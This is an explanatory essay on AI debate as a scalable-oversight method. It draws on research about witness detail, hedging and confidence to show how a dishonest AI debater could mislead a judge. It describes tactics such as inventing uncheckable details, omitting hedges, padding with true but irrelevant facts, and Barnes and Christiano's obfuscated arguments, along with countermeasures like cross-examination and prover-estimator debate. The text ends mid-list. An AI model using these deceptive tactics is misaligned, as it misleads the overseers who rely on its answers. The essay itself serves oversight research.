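Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, and each of three independent witnesses is twice as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If all three report it, the odds are multiplied by 2 × 2 × 2, which raises the probability to 47%. If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, the odds just double and the probability reaches 18%. Similarly, a debater who makes the same point in three different ways has given the judge only one piece of evidence.

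Witnesses must also have some credibility to begin with. The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought that enough agreement between independent witnesses could support a claim even if no single report supported it on its own. Huemer (1997) and Olsson (2002) showed that this fails under the usual definition of independence. A witness who is equally likely to report the claim whether it is true or false multiplies its odds by 1, so adding more such witnesses doesn't change the odds. Huemer later questioned that definition and proposed another under which BonJour's view is at least possible.

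Even when witnesses are independent and partly credible, a more coherent story is not always more likely to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bovens and Hartmann's proof compares sets of three claims and shows that which set is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. The invented figures below give the probability, before anyone speaks, that a given number of the claims in each story are true.

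| | All three true | Two true | One true | None true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | 5% | 30% | 10% | 55% |
| Story 2 | 5% | 20% | 70% | 5% |

Now suppose three witnesses each report one claim. If each witness is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true, the probability that the whole story is true is 61% for Story 1 and 65% for Story 2. If each is only twice as likely, the probabilities are 17% and 15%. The more reliable witnesses rarely make more than one mistake between them, which favours Story 2 because Story 1 is more likely to contain exactly one false claim. The less reliable witnesses make more mistakes, which favours Story 1 because Story 2 so often contains two false claims. A measure of coherence based only on the claims ranks the stories the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

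Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. These proofs show that higher coherence doesn't guarantee higher probability, but it can still be a useful sign. In Angere's simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability under nearly all the established measures.

The results matter for trials because jurors rely heavily on how coherent a story is. Schubert and Olsson (2013), in *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, note that this practice is legitimate only if coherence is a plausible guide to justified belief.

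### Trivial details in testimony

In the late 1980s, the psychologists Bell and Loftus tested whether mock jurors give weight to details that have little to do with the case. In one experiment, people read about a civil suit in which each side's eyewitness contradicted the other's. The relative amount of detail in the two accounts affected which witness people believed and how they divided the blame.

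Another group read about a robbery and murder, again with conflicting eyewitnesses. The amount of detail in the prosecution witness's testimony affected both their judgments of guilt and their view of the witnesses. Some reasoned that a witness who gave more detail had a better memory for trivial things and therefore for the culprit. Bell and Loftus called the effect "trivial persuasion" in the title of their 1989 paper.

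In these experiments, as in a debate, a person must choose between two conflicting accounts. They also show that details can persuade by making a speaker more credible, since some jurors took the details as a sign of a good witness. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments can't separate that effect from the appeal of the story, because they gave people no competing speakers.

Later evidence is less clear. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* reports that Bell and Jones (1994) found no statistically significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty in four studies. However, a juror might think two witnesses are equally honest and still trust the memory of the one who recalls more.

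That trust may be misplaced. Psychology and Society also describes a finding by Wells and Leippe (1981) that people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately, possibly because a witness who studies the culprit's face pays less attention to the surroundings. The jurors' inference is reasonable only if accurate witnesses supply more of these details than inaccurate ones. Suppose instead that 30% of accurate witnesses and 50% of inaccurate ones supply them. If half of all witnesses are accurate, a witness who supplies these details has only a 38% chance of being accurate.

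### Judging lies by detail alone

Detail can be a good sign that a speaker is truthful when liars find it hard to produce. On average, people's accuracy at detecting lies is only about four percentage points above chance. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports nine studies that tested whether people would do better if they used only the best available cue.

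Most of the early studies used short handwritten alibis from students in Amsterdam. Some students had spent 15 minutes on campus and described what they did. Others had acted out the theft of an exam and then pretended to have been there as ordinary students. In two of the studies, 338 people recruited online rated these alibis on a scale from −100 to +100. Different groups rated how truthful, how detailed, or how verifiable the alibis were.

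| What people rated | Average for true alibis | Average for false alibis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, using any cue | 27.1 | 25.4 | 50–52% |
| Amount of detail | 36.7 | 15.3 | 65–67% |
| Verifiability | 38.7 | 17.0 | 69–70% |

To calculate accuracy, the researchers averaged each alibi's ratings and then applied the best cutoff from one study to the averages in the other. The figures therefore measure a group's pooled judgment, and a single rater would probably be less accurate.

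People who were free to use any cue barely distinguished true alibis from false ones, even though they had the useful information. This seems to conflict with the idea that listeners always give detail too much weight. Verschuere and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated statements on 11 cues. They recognized that the true statements contained more detail, but their verdicts were no better than chance. When people suspect a lie, other impressions can apparently outweigh the amount of detail.

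In one study, people judged truthfulness less accurately when they were told to use more cues. The 405 participants judged statements either by detail alone or by detail, emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory. Accuracy was 66.4% with detail alone and 59.1% with all four cues. Using a single cue did little good when the cue was poor. In another study, ratings of how much speakers looked away barely separated liars from truth-tellers.

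Verschuere and colleagues also tried the method in live interviews. Four interviewers scored 44 people for detail from 0 to 10 and accepted any account that scored at least 6. They accepted 91% of the true accounts and 33% of the false ones. If half of all accounts are true, an accepted account has a 73% chance of being true, as in the calculation about witnesses to the fire, and a rejected account has about a 12% chance. These rates are rough because the study included only 21 liars.

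The researchers had told the liars to lie, and the stakes were small. Interviewees received a reward if the interviewer believed them, but the false alibis described an ordinary quarter of an hour on campus. Verschuere and colleagues warn that people with more at stake may add details to make their lies more believable. They also limit their conclusion to accounts of past events in which honest speakers are able and willing to be specific, so it doesn't cover an honest debater who doesn't know how the fire started.

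The rule is also easy to defeat once liars know about it. If the liars in the interviews had learned to score 6 as often as the truth-tellers, the interviewers would have accepted 91% of the false accounts too. Their overall accuracy would have fallen from 79% to 50%, and they could not have told from any single interview that the rule had stopped working.

### Details that someone could check

The psychologists Nahari and Vrij have studied checkable details as a sign of truthfulness. Liars want to sound detailed but worry that someone will check what they say, so they may prefer details that nobody can check. An honest person has no such reason to leave out the name of a companion or the shop where she used her card.

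Verschuere and colleagues counted an activity as verifiable if it left a record, such as camera footage or a card payment, or if an identifiable witness was there. Trained coders had found an average of 8.3 verifiable details in the true Amsterdam alibis and 3.5 in the false ones. Untrained people who rated verifiability at a glance separated true alibis from false ones about as well as people who rated detail.

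Nobody in these studies checked the alibis. The cue worked because liars gave fewer checkable details, which they will do only if they expect that someone could check or haven't thought of faking such details. Judges can guard against faked details by checking some of them. A debater that names 11:25 takes a real risk only if the judge can obtain the alarm log. Otherwise, the time deserves little weight.

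Some parts of the Reyes story are also much easier to check than others. A personnel file should show whether the company planned to dismiss him, but no record will show who lit the packing material at 11:40 unless a camera covered the loading door. Both details sound specific, so a judge who asks only how detailed the story is will treat them alike. An opponent can help the judge by pointing out what evidence should exist if the story is true.

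### Vividness

A vivid account can contain little information. "The flames ran up the cardboard and the windows burst" gives a clear picture of the fire but little information about who started it. "He switched off panel 4 at 11:25" is dull but gives a specific action and time.

Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review of the experiments found little support for the common assumption that vivid messages are more persuasive. Concrete language and pictures made no consistent difference. Stories about individual cases did tend to persuade people more than statistics, but a case history differs from a table of figures in more than vividness. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness may matter more when several messages compete for attention. A 2016 meta-analysis by Blondé and Girandola, which combined results from many experiments, found more support for the idea that vividness persuades.

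This evidence suggests caution about which features of a detailed story make it persuasive. A motive explains why Reyes would set a fire, and a precise time may suggest that the speaker has seen a record, but a description of the flames does neither. If vividness has only a weak or occasional effect, a dishonest debater would gain more from motives and details that seem to come from records than from colourful language, and telling debaters to write plainly would not remove much of that advantage.

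### When invention costs nothing

Detail is some evidence that a human witness is truthful, because the witness needs a memory or some effort to produce it and because a false detail may expose a lie. A language model can write about an invented event as fluently and easily as a real one, and it has no memory of being at the scene. If two AI debaters have read the same file on a warehouse fire, extra detail from one of them doesn't show that it has seen more evidence.

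Dishonest debaters may even give detailed accounts more often than honest ones. An honest debater gives details only when it has grounds for them, so it may have few to offer about a fire whose cause is uncertain. Suppose honest debaters give a detailed account 40% of the time and dishonest ones 90%. If a debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest before it speaks, one that gives a detailed account has only a 31% chance of being honest.

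A judge who sees both sides can compare them, which makes the right rates more important still. Suppose one debater gives a detailed account and the other doesn't, and the judge assumes the rates for the human witnesses, 80% for honest speakers and 30% for the rest. If the two debaters' choices are independent, the detailed one is honest with a probability of

(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%

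If the true rates are 40% and 90%, the correct figure is

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.58, or about 7%

The judge follows the rules of probability in both cases. The mistake is applying experience of human speakers to AI debaters. These rates are invented, and real ones would vary with the question and with what the debaters know, but trusting detail could mislead a judge of AI debates even though it works well with human witnesses.

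Developers could try to measure how often honest and dishonest debaters supply names, times and motives by running debates on questions whose answers the developers already know. They could then tell judges how much weight to give such details. This would help most if the debaters did not change afterwards. If training continues and judges reward detail, dishonest debaters will learn to supply more of it, and the measured rates will soon be out of date.

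A detail keeps its value as evidence if a dishonest debater can't supply it as easily as an honest one. Examples include a password the judge can test, a passage the judge can find in the file, and a prediction about a record neither debater has seen. If the honest debater predicts that the maintenance log will show a blown fuse on the wiring in question, and the judge opens the log and finds it, the judge has evidence that fluent writing alone could not provide.

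## Why a hedged answer can look weaker

An honest debater who doesn't know exactly how the warehouse fire started may be able to say only that it was probably an accident. This answer tells the judge less than a definite one would, and it makes the debater sound less knowledgeable. These are separate effects, because a speaker can give a wide range confidently ("It is definitely between 3% and 12%") or an exact figure tentatively ("Maybe 7%?").

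### The maxim of value

Listeners want answers to be informative as well as true. Under Grice's rules of conversation, speakers should say only what is true, and as much of it as the listener needs. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that these rules assume the speaker knows the truth. A speaker who doesn't can guarantee being right only by saying something empty, such as "Inflation will continue so long as prices rise". For uncertain speakers, they proposed a "maxim of value", which is to choose the message with the highest expected value:

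expected value = information if the message is true × probability that it is true

They illustrated it with two forecasts of inflation, "6% to 9%" and "3% to 12%". The wider forecast is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may be more valuable.

Suppose, for example, that inflation could lie anywhere from 0% to 32%, and that each bit of information halves the range of possibilities. A correct forecast 3 percentage points wide then provides log2(32/3) bits, or about 3.4.

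| Forecast | Information if true | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 32% | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| 3% to 12% | 1.8 bits | 0.9 | 1.6 bits |
| 6% to 9% | 3.4 bits | 0.6 | 2.0 bits |
| 7% to 8% | 5.0 bits | 0.25 | 1.3 bits |

The forecast "6% to 9%" is worth more than "3% to 12%", although it is less probable, and it would still be worth more as long as its probability was above about 0.48. The narrowest forecast is too likely to be wrong, and the widest is worthless even though it is certain to be right.

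The formula gives a false message a value of zero, but acting on a false message can do harm. If each false message instead had a value of −c bits, the wider of the two middle forecasts would be worth about 1.65 − 0.1c bits and the narrower about 2.05 − 0.4c. The wider one would be better if c were above about 1.3. Since a wrong verdict can train a debater to deceive, the judge of a debate has reason to give false answers a negative value.

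A judge who followed the maxim without such a penalty could prefer the story that Daniel Reyes set the fire while thinking it very unlikely. In the earlier example, an accident had a probability of 0.70 and the whole Reyes story had one of about 0.02. The judge already thinks an accident likely, so "It was an accident" provides only log2(1/0.70), or about 0.5 bits, and its expected value is 0.36 bits. The Reyes story would provide 5.7 bits if true. Multiplying that by a probability of 0.02 gives an expected value of 0.11 bits, but multiplying it by 0.07 would give 0.40 bits, more than the value of the accident. The judge would then value the accusation more while still thinking an accident ten times as likely.

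The original debate proposal suggested that the judge choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. That instruction prevents this mistake only if the judge treats truth as a requirement and doesn't trade it against usefulness.

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that the maxim could justify answering "What do you think Linda is up to these days?" with "feminist bank teller" rather than "bank teller". The longer answer is much more informative and only somewhat less likely to be true. But they gave two reasons why the maxim does not fully explain the conjunction fallacy. People who are asked to rank statements by probability are unlikely to think they should rank by informational value. People also commit the fallacy when they estimate numbers or choose bets, where the rules of conversation don't apply.

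They did think that a preference for informative statements could make the conjunction rule harder to see, by biasing people's answers as resemblance does. A judge could therefore know that she is supposed to pick the true answer and still favour the more informative one.

### Narrow estimates that miss

Experiments on numerical estimates show that listeners will accept some error in return for precision. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) reported three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. For one question, people learned that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987, then compared the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". Only the wider range contained the correct number, but 90% preferred the narrower one.

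That choice is easier to defend than it may seem, because someone who needed a single figure would have done slightly better with the narrow range. Its midpoint, 145, is 14 too low, while the midpoint of the wide range, 175, is 16 too high.

People do not ignore error altogether. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, suggested that listeners judge an error relative to the precision the speaker claimed:

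normalized error = (true answer − midpoint of the range) / width of the range

The midpoints of "120–140" and "130–132" are about equally far from 159. Dividing that distance by the width of the range gives a normalized error of about 1.5 for the first and 14 for the second, so the second should seem much worse. But listeners weigh this error against how informative the range is.

In a debate about who set a fire, however, an answer can't be nearly right in the same way. An estimate of 145 countries is useful to someone who wants a rough figure, but the name Reyes is no use if the fire was an accident. The people in the United Nations study also knew the right answer when they chose, so the narrow range had not misled them. The result shows that people value precision, but it doesn't show how far precision would lead them to believe a false accusation.

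Speakers seem to respond to this preference. In a 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 students for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answers to 42 general knowledge questions. The ranges contained the answer only 43% of the time, and the typical student would have needed ranges about 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Another 44 students answered the same questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and their ranges were about as wide as the first group's, so asking for near-certainty made little difference.

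The students may have been overconfident. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a LessWrong post, argues instead that people may give narrow ranges because they are giving up some accuracy to be more informative. A commenter on the post adds that most such studies did not reward people in a way that made an honest range their best choice.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who were free to give a coarser answer still often gave one more precise than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. When "don't know" was allowed, people could use it to avoid the conflict between accuracy and informativeness, but a debater who must defend one of two answers usually can't.

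Yaniv and Foster suggested that timing adds to the pressure to be precise. A listener can see at once whether an estimate is informative, but usually finds out later whether it was accurate. In debate training, the reward comes with the verdict. If nobody can check the answer afterwards, a debater may gain from being precise and never be penalized for being wrong.

### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

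Listeners also tend to believe speakers who sound sure, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works well when people who know more also sound more confident. According to MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, people rely on a speaker's confidence when they have no other information, because they assume it shows how likely the speaker is to be right. People change their view when they learn about the speaker's calibration, which is how well the speaker's confidence matches their accuracy.

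In two experiments reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that errors in testimony damaged witnesses' credibility more when the witnesses had been confident about the mistaken part. The British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist, describes a case with two witnesses to a car accident. People at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

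An invented example shows why this change of mind can be reasonable. Suppose a witness who sounds certain is equally likely to be a careful speaker, who is right 95% of the time when certain, or a careless one, who is right 60% of the time. A confident statement from this witness is then about 78% likely to be true. If one such statement turns out to be false, the probability that the witness is careful falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%, and the chance that the next confident statement is true falls to about 64%. If the witness had called the false statement a guess, the mistake would reduce trust in the witness less, because careful speakers' guesses are often wrong too.

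Young children do not seem to make this adjustment. In four experiments, *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* compared adults with children aged five and six. Both groups used a speaker's confidence and accuracy to judge credibility, but only the adults marked speakers down for poor calibration.

The correction could help an honest debater who hedges, but only if the judge finds out that the confident opponent was wrong. The researchers supplied that information in the witness experiments, whereas a debater accused of a mistake can deny it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows that when people received feedback on earlier answers, an assistant with a helpful record was more persuasive than one with an unhelpful record. Without feedback, its record had no effect.

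The participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the assistant had misled them. After talking to it or seeing its hint, they were on average 81% confident in their answers to the introductory questions, but only 54% of those answers were correct. A misled judge may therefore feel no need to check the confident debater's claims.

### Hedging by AI systems

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) separates the effects of confident wording and length more clearly. Participants saw questions with a language model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. In the main comparison, 179 people saw answers that began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or none.

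People rated less confident answers as less likely to be correct and answers with longer explanations as more likely to be correct. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by how often people gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.50. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with no explanation, but the difference was not reliable.

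An honest debater who adds pages of explanation to a hedged answer might therefore regain some credibility, but a dishonest debater can write just as much. The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all older models, and nobody argued against their answers.

Hedges helped people judge a model's answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence by the probability the model assigned to its answer, then selected the responses whose wording matched it, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. With these responses, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they often didn't know enough to find the right answer themselves.

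A dishonest debater may only need to leave out hedges to benefit from sounding confident. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual people saw hard geography questions and the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on about 65% of the answers with strongly confident wording and on fewer of those with hedges. Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely even more on plain answers, such as "The answer is", than on strongly confident ones.

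The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, perhaps because tentative phrases are so common in Japanese that they carry less information. The task probably exaggerated the influence of wording in every language, because participants saw neither the answer nor any reasons for it, whereas a debate judge also has arguments to consider.

Hedging may not always lower trust. Rathi and colleagues cite a study by Xu, Song and Lee (2025) in which a medium level of stated uncertainty increased it. A speaker who admits some doubt may seem more careful than one who admits none.

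Hedging most clearly hurts an honest speaker when the hedged answer is correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges on an AI partner's moves in a shared task. In one condition, the researchers hedged only the moves they knew to be wrong. People's acceptance of those moves fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct moves barely changed.

In another condition, the AI system hedged moves based on its own estimate of uncertainty, and 69% of the moves it hedged were wrong. Acceptance of the correct moves it hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the wrong moves it failed to hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, possibly because people took the lack of a hedge as a sign that the move was safe. These differences are uncertain because no overall comparison for this condition was statistically significant. But if the pattern is real, an honest debater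 who hedges a true answer could lose much of the judge's support, and an opponent who never hedges could gain some.

### Numbers and labels

Stating uncertainty as a number may do less harm than these results suggest. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, found that numerical statements of uncertainty reduced trust in a source only slightly. Their readers saw published facts and figures, with no rival source claiming to be certain.

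In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence indicators for chatbots on 5,151 people. Each person read one correct or incorrect answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Many answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase. Before learning whether the answer was correct, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62.

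Telling people that the chatbot was confident raised perceived accuracy only slightly, but by about as much as giving them a correct answer did. The same people rated correct answers 3.77 on average and incorrect ones 3.62.

People trusted answers with percentages slightly less than answers with labels, though neither differed significantly from answers with no indicator. Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Trust fell sharply when an answer turned out to be wrong, and it fell more after confident errors than after tentative ones. This agrees with the research on witnesses, and in both cases the effect appeared only after someone told people the truth.

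Listeners can also misread a number if they don't know what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about answers marked with a confidence level. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it showed how much of the answer was correct or how closely it followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A debater who says "70%" should therefore say what has a 70% chance of being true.

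It also matters which part of an answer the uncertainty applies to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. Showing it for the answer as a whole made people less confident in their own final decisions. Showing it for each token (a word or part of a word) made people agree with the model more often but did not help them find its errors. A dishonest debater might admit doubt about a few harmless words to look open without weakening the accusation.

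### Real uncertainty and vague language

A hedge helps a judge when it reflects what the debater knows and would change with the evidence. "There is about a 70% chance that the fire was an accident" is a useful hedge if the debater has grounds for the figure. "Various factors may have contributed" also sounds cautious, but it would be true of almost any fire, so the judge cannot test or use it.

Wording alone can't show which kind of hedge a speaker is using. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) made AI explanations sound hedged, neutral or confident by swapping in words such as "possibly", "likely" or "definitely". The researchers assigned the tone at random, whether or not the explanation contained an error. Trained debaters could swap words in the same way whenever judges reward it.

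Language models do not hedge reliably. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which models used few hedges because they favoured answers that sounded helpful and decisive. It also describes a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, however good or bad their explanations were. A judge would have no reason to lower her estimate to 70%, or raise it to 94%, because such a model gave that figure.

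Developers can test a debater's hedges on questions with known answers. If the debater is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims to which it gives a 70% chance will be true. They can also score its probabilities so that false certainty costs more than honest doubt. One such rule gives a score of

1 + log2(probability that the debater gave to the true answer)

On a question with two possible answers, a debater who gives each a probability of 0.5 scores zero. A debater who believes there is a 0.70 probability that a fire was an accident, and says so, has an expected score of 0.12. If it claims 0.99, it scores more when the fire was an accident but loses 5.6 when it was not, and its expected score falls to −1.0. There is no such penalty when the judge simply picks a winner, so claiming 0.99 may win more often.

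### Answering precisely without overstating

An honest debater can often give a definite answer and hedge only the uncertain part. Suppose door and camera records showed that nobody had been in the warehouse all day, and investigators had ruled out a device left there earlier. The debater could say that the fire was an accident, but either of two circuits might have started it. "Probably, though the maintenance records are incomplete" would be a worse answer, because it makes doubt about which circuit started the fire sound like doubt about whether it was an accident.

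If the answer itself is uncertain, the debater can give a precise probability and the reasons for it. For example, it could put the chance that the fire was an accident at 70%, because the fire began beside old wiring. It could add that the chance would fall to 40% if the missing maintenance records showed that an electrician had replaced the wiring.

The judge can check whether these figures fit together. If the debater thinks there is a 20% chance that someone replaced the wiring, the chance of an accident with the old wiring still in place must be 77.5%, because

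0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.775 = 0.70

An opponent can then dispute one of these figures, such as how often electricians replace wiring in warehouses of that age. Consistent figures may still be wrong, but the judge can see which assumption the disagreement depends on.

This approach works only when the debater has grounds for the numbers. A "70%" invented to sound more exact than "probably" would be as misleading as an invented time for the fire. A debater with less evidence could give a range, such as 50% to 85%, and say which missing record is mostly responsible for the range being so wide. If it can't justify a range, it can still state what it has checked and which test would distinguish an electrical fault from arson.

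## How an opponent can use a false account's details against it

A detailed story makes a dishonest debater sound well informed, but it also gives the honest debater more to attack. A record or a witness might contradict any of the false details, and the opponent chooses which one to pursue. "Probably an accident" gives the opponent far less to check than a story about Daniel Reyes, an alarm panel and a pile of packing material.

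### The chance of exposing a lie

Suppose the opponent has a probability p of exposing each false detail, and that these chances are independent. The probability of exposing at least one of n false details is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.2, the probability that the opponent exposes at least one false detail is 20% when there is one, 67% when there are five and 89% when there are ten. Each false detail the liar adds lowers the chance that all of them go unexposed, just as each added detail makes a story less probable.

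The chances of exposing each detail are often not independent. If five details all depend on the same alarm log, and there is a 20% chance that the log survived the fire, the opponent will expose either all five or none. The probability of exposing at least one is then 20%, instead of the 67% it would be if each detail had an independent 20% chance of exposure.

Extra detail can still help a dishonest debater if the judge penalizes an exposed lie only lightly. Suppose the debater wins 40% of debates with a bare accusation and 70% with five false details when none is exposed, and the chance that at least one is exposed is 67%. Adding the details then raises its chance of winning only if it still wins more than about 25% of the debates in which the judge sees a lie exposed. A debater would therefore learn in training to add detail when the judge is forgiving and leave it out when the judge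 is strict.

The figure of 0.2 also depends on the opponent's skill and the length of the debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), most wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge had ended a quarter of the misjudged debates after one round.

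### Details that are hard to attack

The formula applies only to details that are false and that someone can check. A dishonest debater can fill a story with true but irrelevant facts, such as the weather that night or the colour of the loading door. The debater can also invent things that leave no trace, such as what Reyes muttered to himself. If four of ten details are true but irrelevant and another four are impossible to check, the opponent can disprove only two, and the probability of exposure falls from 89% to 36%, though all ten may still impress the judge.

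A judge can respond by counting unsupported claims against the speaker. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns debates about mathematics problems, the judge's instructions allow a debater to use standard undergraduate results without proof, for example. But if its solution relies on a more advanced outside result and doesn't prove it, the judge must treat the solution as incorrect. The instructions warn that the debater might cite results that don't exist.

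This rule suits mathematics, where an honest debater can usually supply a proof. But it would also defeat many true accounts of past events, because nobody can give a mathematical proof of who stood by a loading door at 11:40.

Even when a detail can be checked, checking it may not help. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong. However, nobody argued the other side in that experiment.

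### Dropping a refuted detail

Suppose the honest debater obtains the alarm panel's log, and it shows no shutdown that night. The dishonest debater can reply that Reyes must have lit the fire with the alarm on, and still answer "not an accident", because disproving the shutdown does not disprove that the fire was set deliberately.

In the earlier example, the whole Reyes story had a probability of about 0.02 and "not an accident" had one of 0.30. If the judge learns only that the whole story is not true, the probability of "not an accident" becomes

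(0.30 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.29

But the judge has also learned something about the speaker. Suppose opponents catch dishonest debaters in a false detail 67% of the time, and catch honest ones, who sometimes make mistakes, 10% of the time. The probability that the fire was not an accident is then

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.67), or about 0.06

Most of the damage from an exposed lie therefore comes from the loss of credibility. That loss is smaller when honest debaters make false statements more often. If opponents caught honest debaters in a false statement half the time, the probability would fall only to about 0.24. When honest debaters guess at details to match an opponent's vivid account, they make exposure less informative for the judge.

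A dishonest debater can also stay vague until it knows which detail is under attack. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a rule against this, called cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no record of what was said afterward. If the copy says that Reyes switched off the alarm, and the debater now says he left it on, the opponent can show the judge both answers. A dishonest debater must either settle the details in advance, which gives the opponent specific claims to attack, or risk contradicting itself.

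Exposing a flaw in a false account helps only if the judge sees why the flaw matters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined debates that a language model had judged wrongly and found that the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the dishonest argument, but the judge had failed to use the information. A newer study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved the verdicts of judges above a certain level of ability.

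A rebuttal may also rest on something that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues raised this problem in the original debate proposal when they asked whether any argument could persuade a judge to give up a false belief. If the judge is sure that resentful employees often burn down warehouses, the honest debater's correct figure for how often this happens may look like just another disputed claim.

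### Flaws that neither debater can find

The exposure argument assumes that the honest debater can find at least one of the false details. Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often make this very difficult by using what they called an obfuscated argument. Such an argument is long and has only a few wrong steps, and neither debater knows which steps are wrong, although both know that the conclusion is false.

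Suppose the dishonest debater argues that no wiring fault started the warehouse fire, and claims separately for each of the building's 40 circuits that it was sound. A laboratory has found signs of an electrical fault in the debris, so the honest debater knows that one circuit failed but cannot tell which. If the judge examines one circuit at random, the chance of finding the fault is 1 in 40. In the other 39 cases, the judge finds that the dishonest debater was right about the circuit examined.

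The honest debater can say only that each claim has a 97.5% chance of being true. A judge who treats the claims as independent will multiply the probabilities and get 0.975^40, or about 0.36, for the chance that every circuit was sound. The right answer is zero, because if the first 39 circuits were sound, the last one must have failed. The formula for long stories accounts for this by using the probability of each part given the parts before it. A list of 40 separate probabilities leaves out the most important thing the debater knows, which is that the claims can't all be true.

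Ten false details are easier to catch than one, but a single false detail is harder to catch among 40 true ones than on its own. Padding therefore has a different effect here than in the exposure formula.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can defend a false claim F without knowing which step of the argument is false. The debater picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true, then claims that A is true and that if A is true, F is true. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. The debater then splits each claim in the same way. After two rounds there are four claims, each with a 25% chance of being the false one, and after ten rounds there are 1,024.

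Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns a very large number that a standard test shows is not prime. The dishonest debater chooses some X and claims that the number has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be wrong, but anyone who could reliably identify the false one could also find the factors, which is too hard for numbers of this size. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They could not find a similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

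Honest arguments can be just as long and dependent on every step as false ones, so length doesn't show that an account is false. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments as trees, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final steps, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. An argument with 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, has a 37% chance of being right throughout. People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in such a chain is right, which helps the dishonest debater, but a judge who corrected for that would also reject many sound arguments.

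The experiments don't show how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws. They also thought the tactic helped a dishonest debater less in ordinary free-text debates, where the debater can already use ambiguity or change the subject. But the tactic doesn't depend on a judge's weakness for good stories, because a judge who correctly rates every step as very likely can still reach the wrong conclusion.

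### Prover-estimator debate

Requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check could avoid the problem, but for a hard question the argument may be impractically long. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the opponent only say how likely each part of the argument is, instead of having to find the flaw.

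The two debaters have different roles. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities.

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it. She also says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
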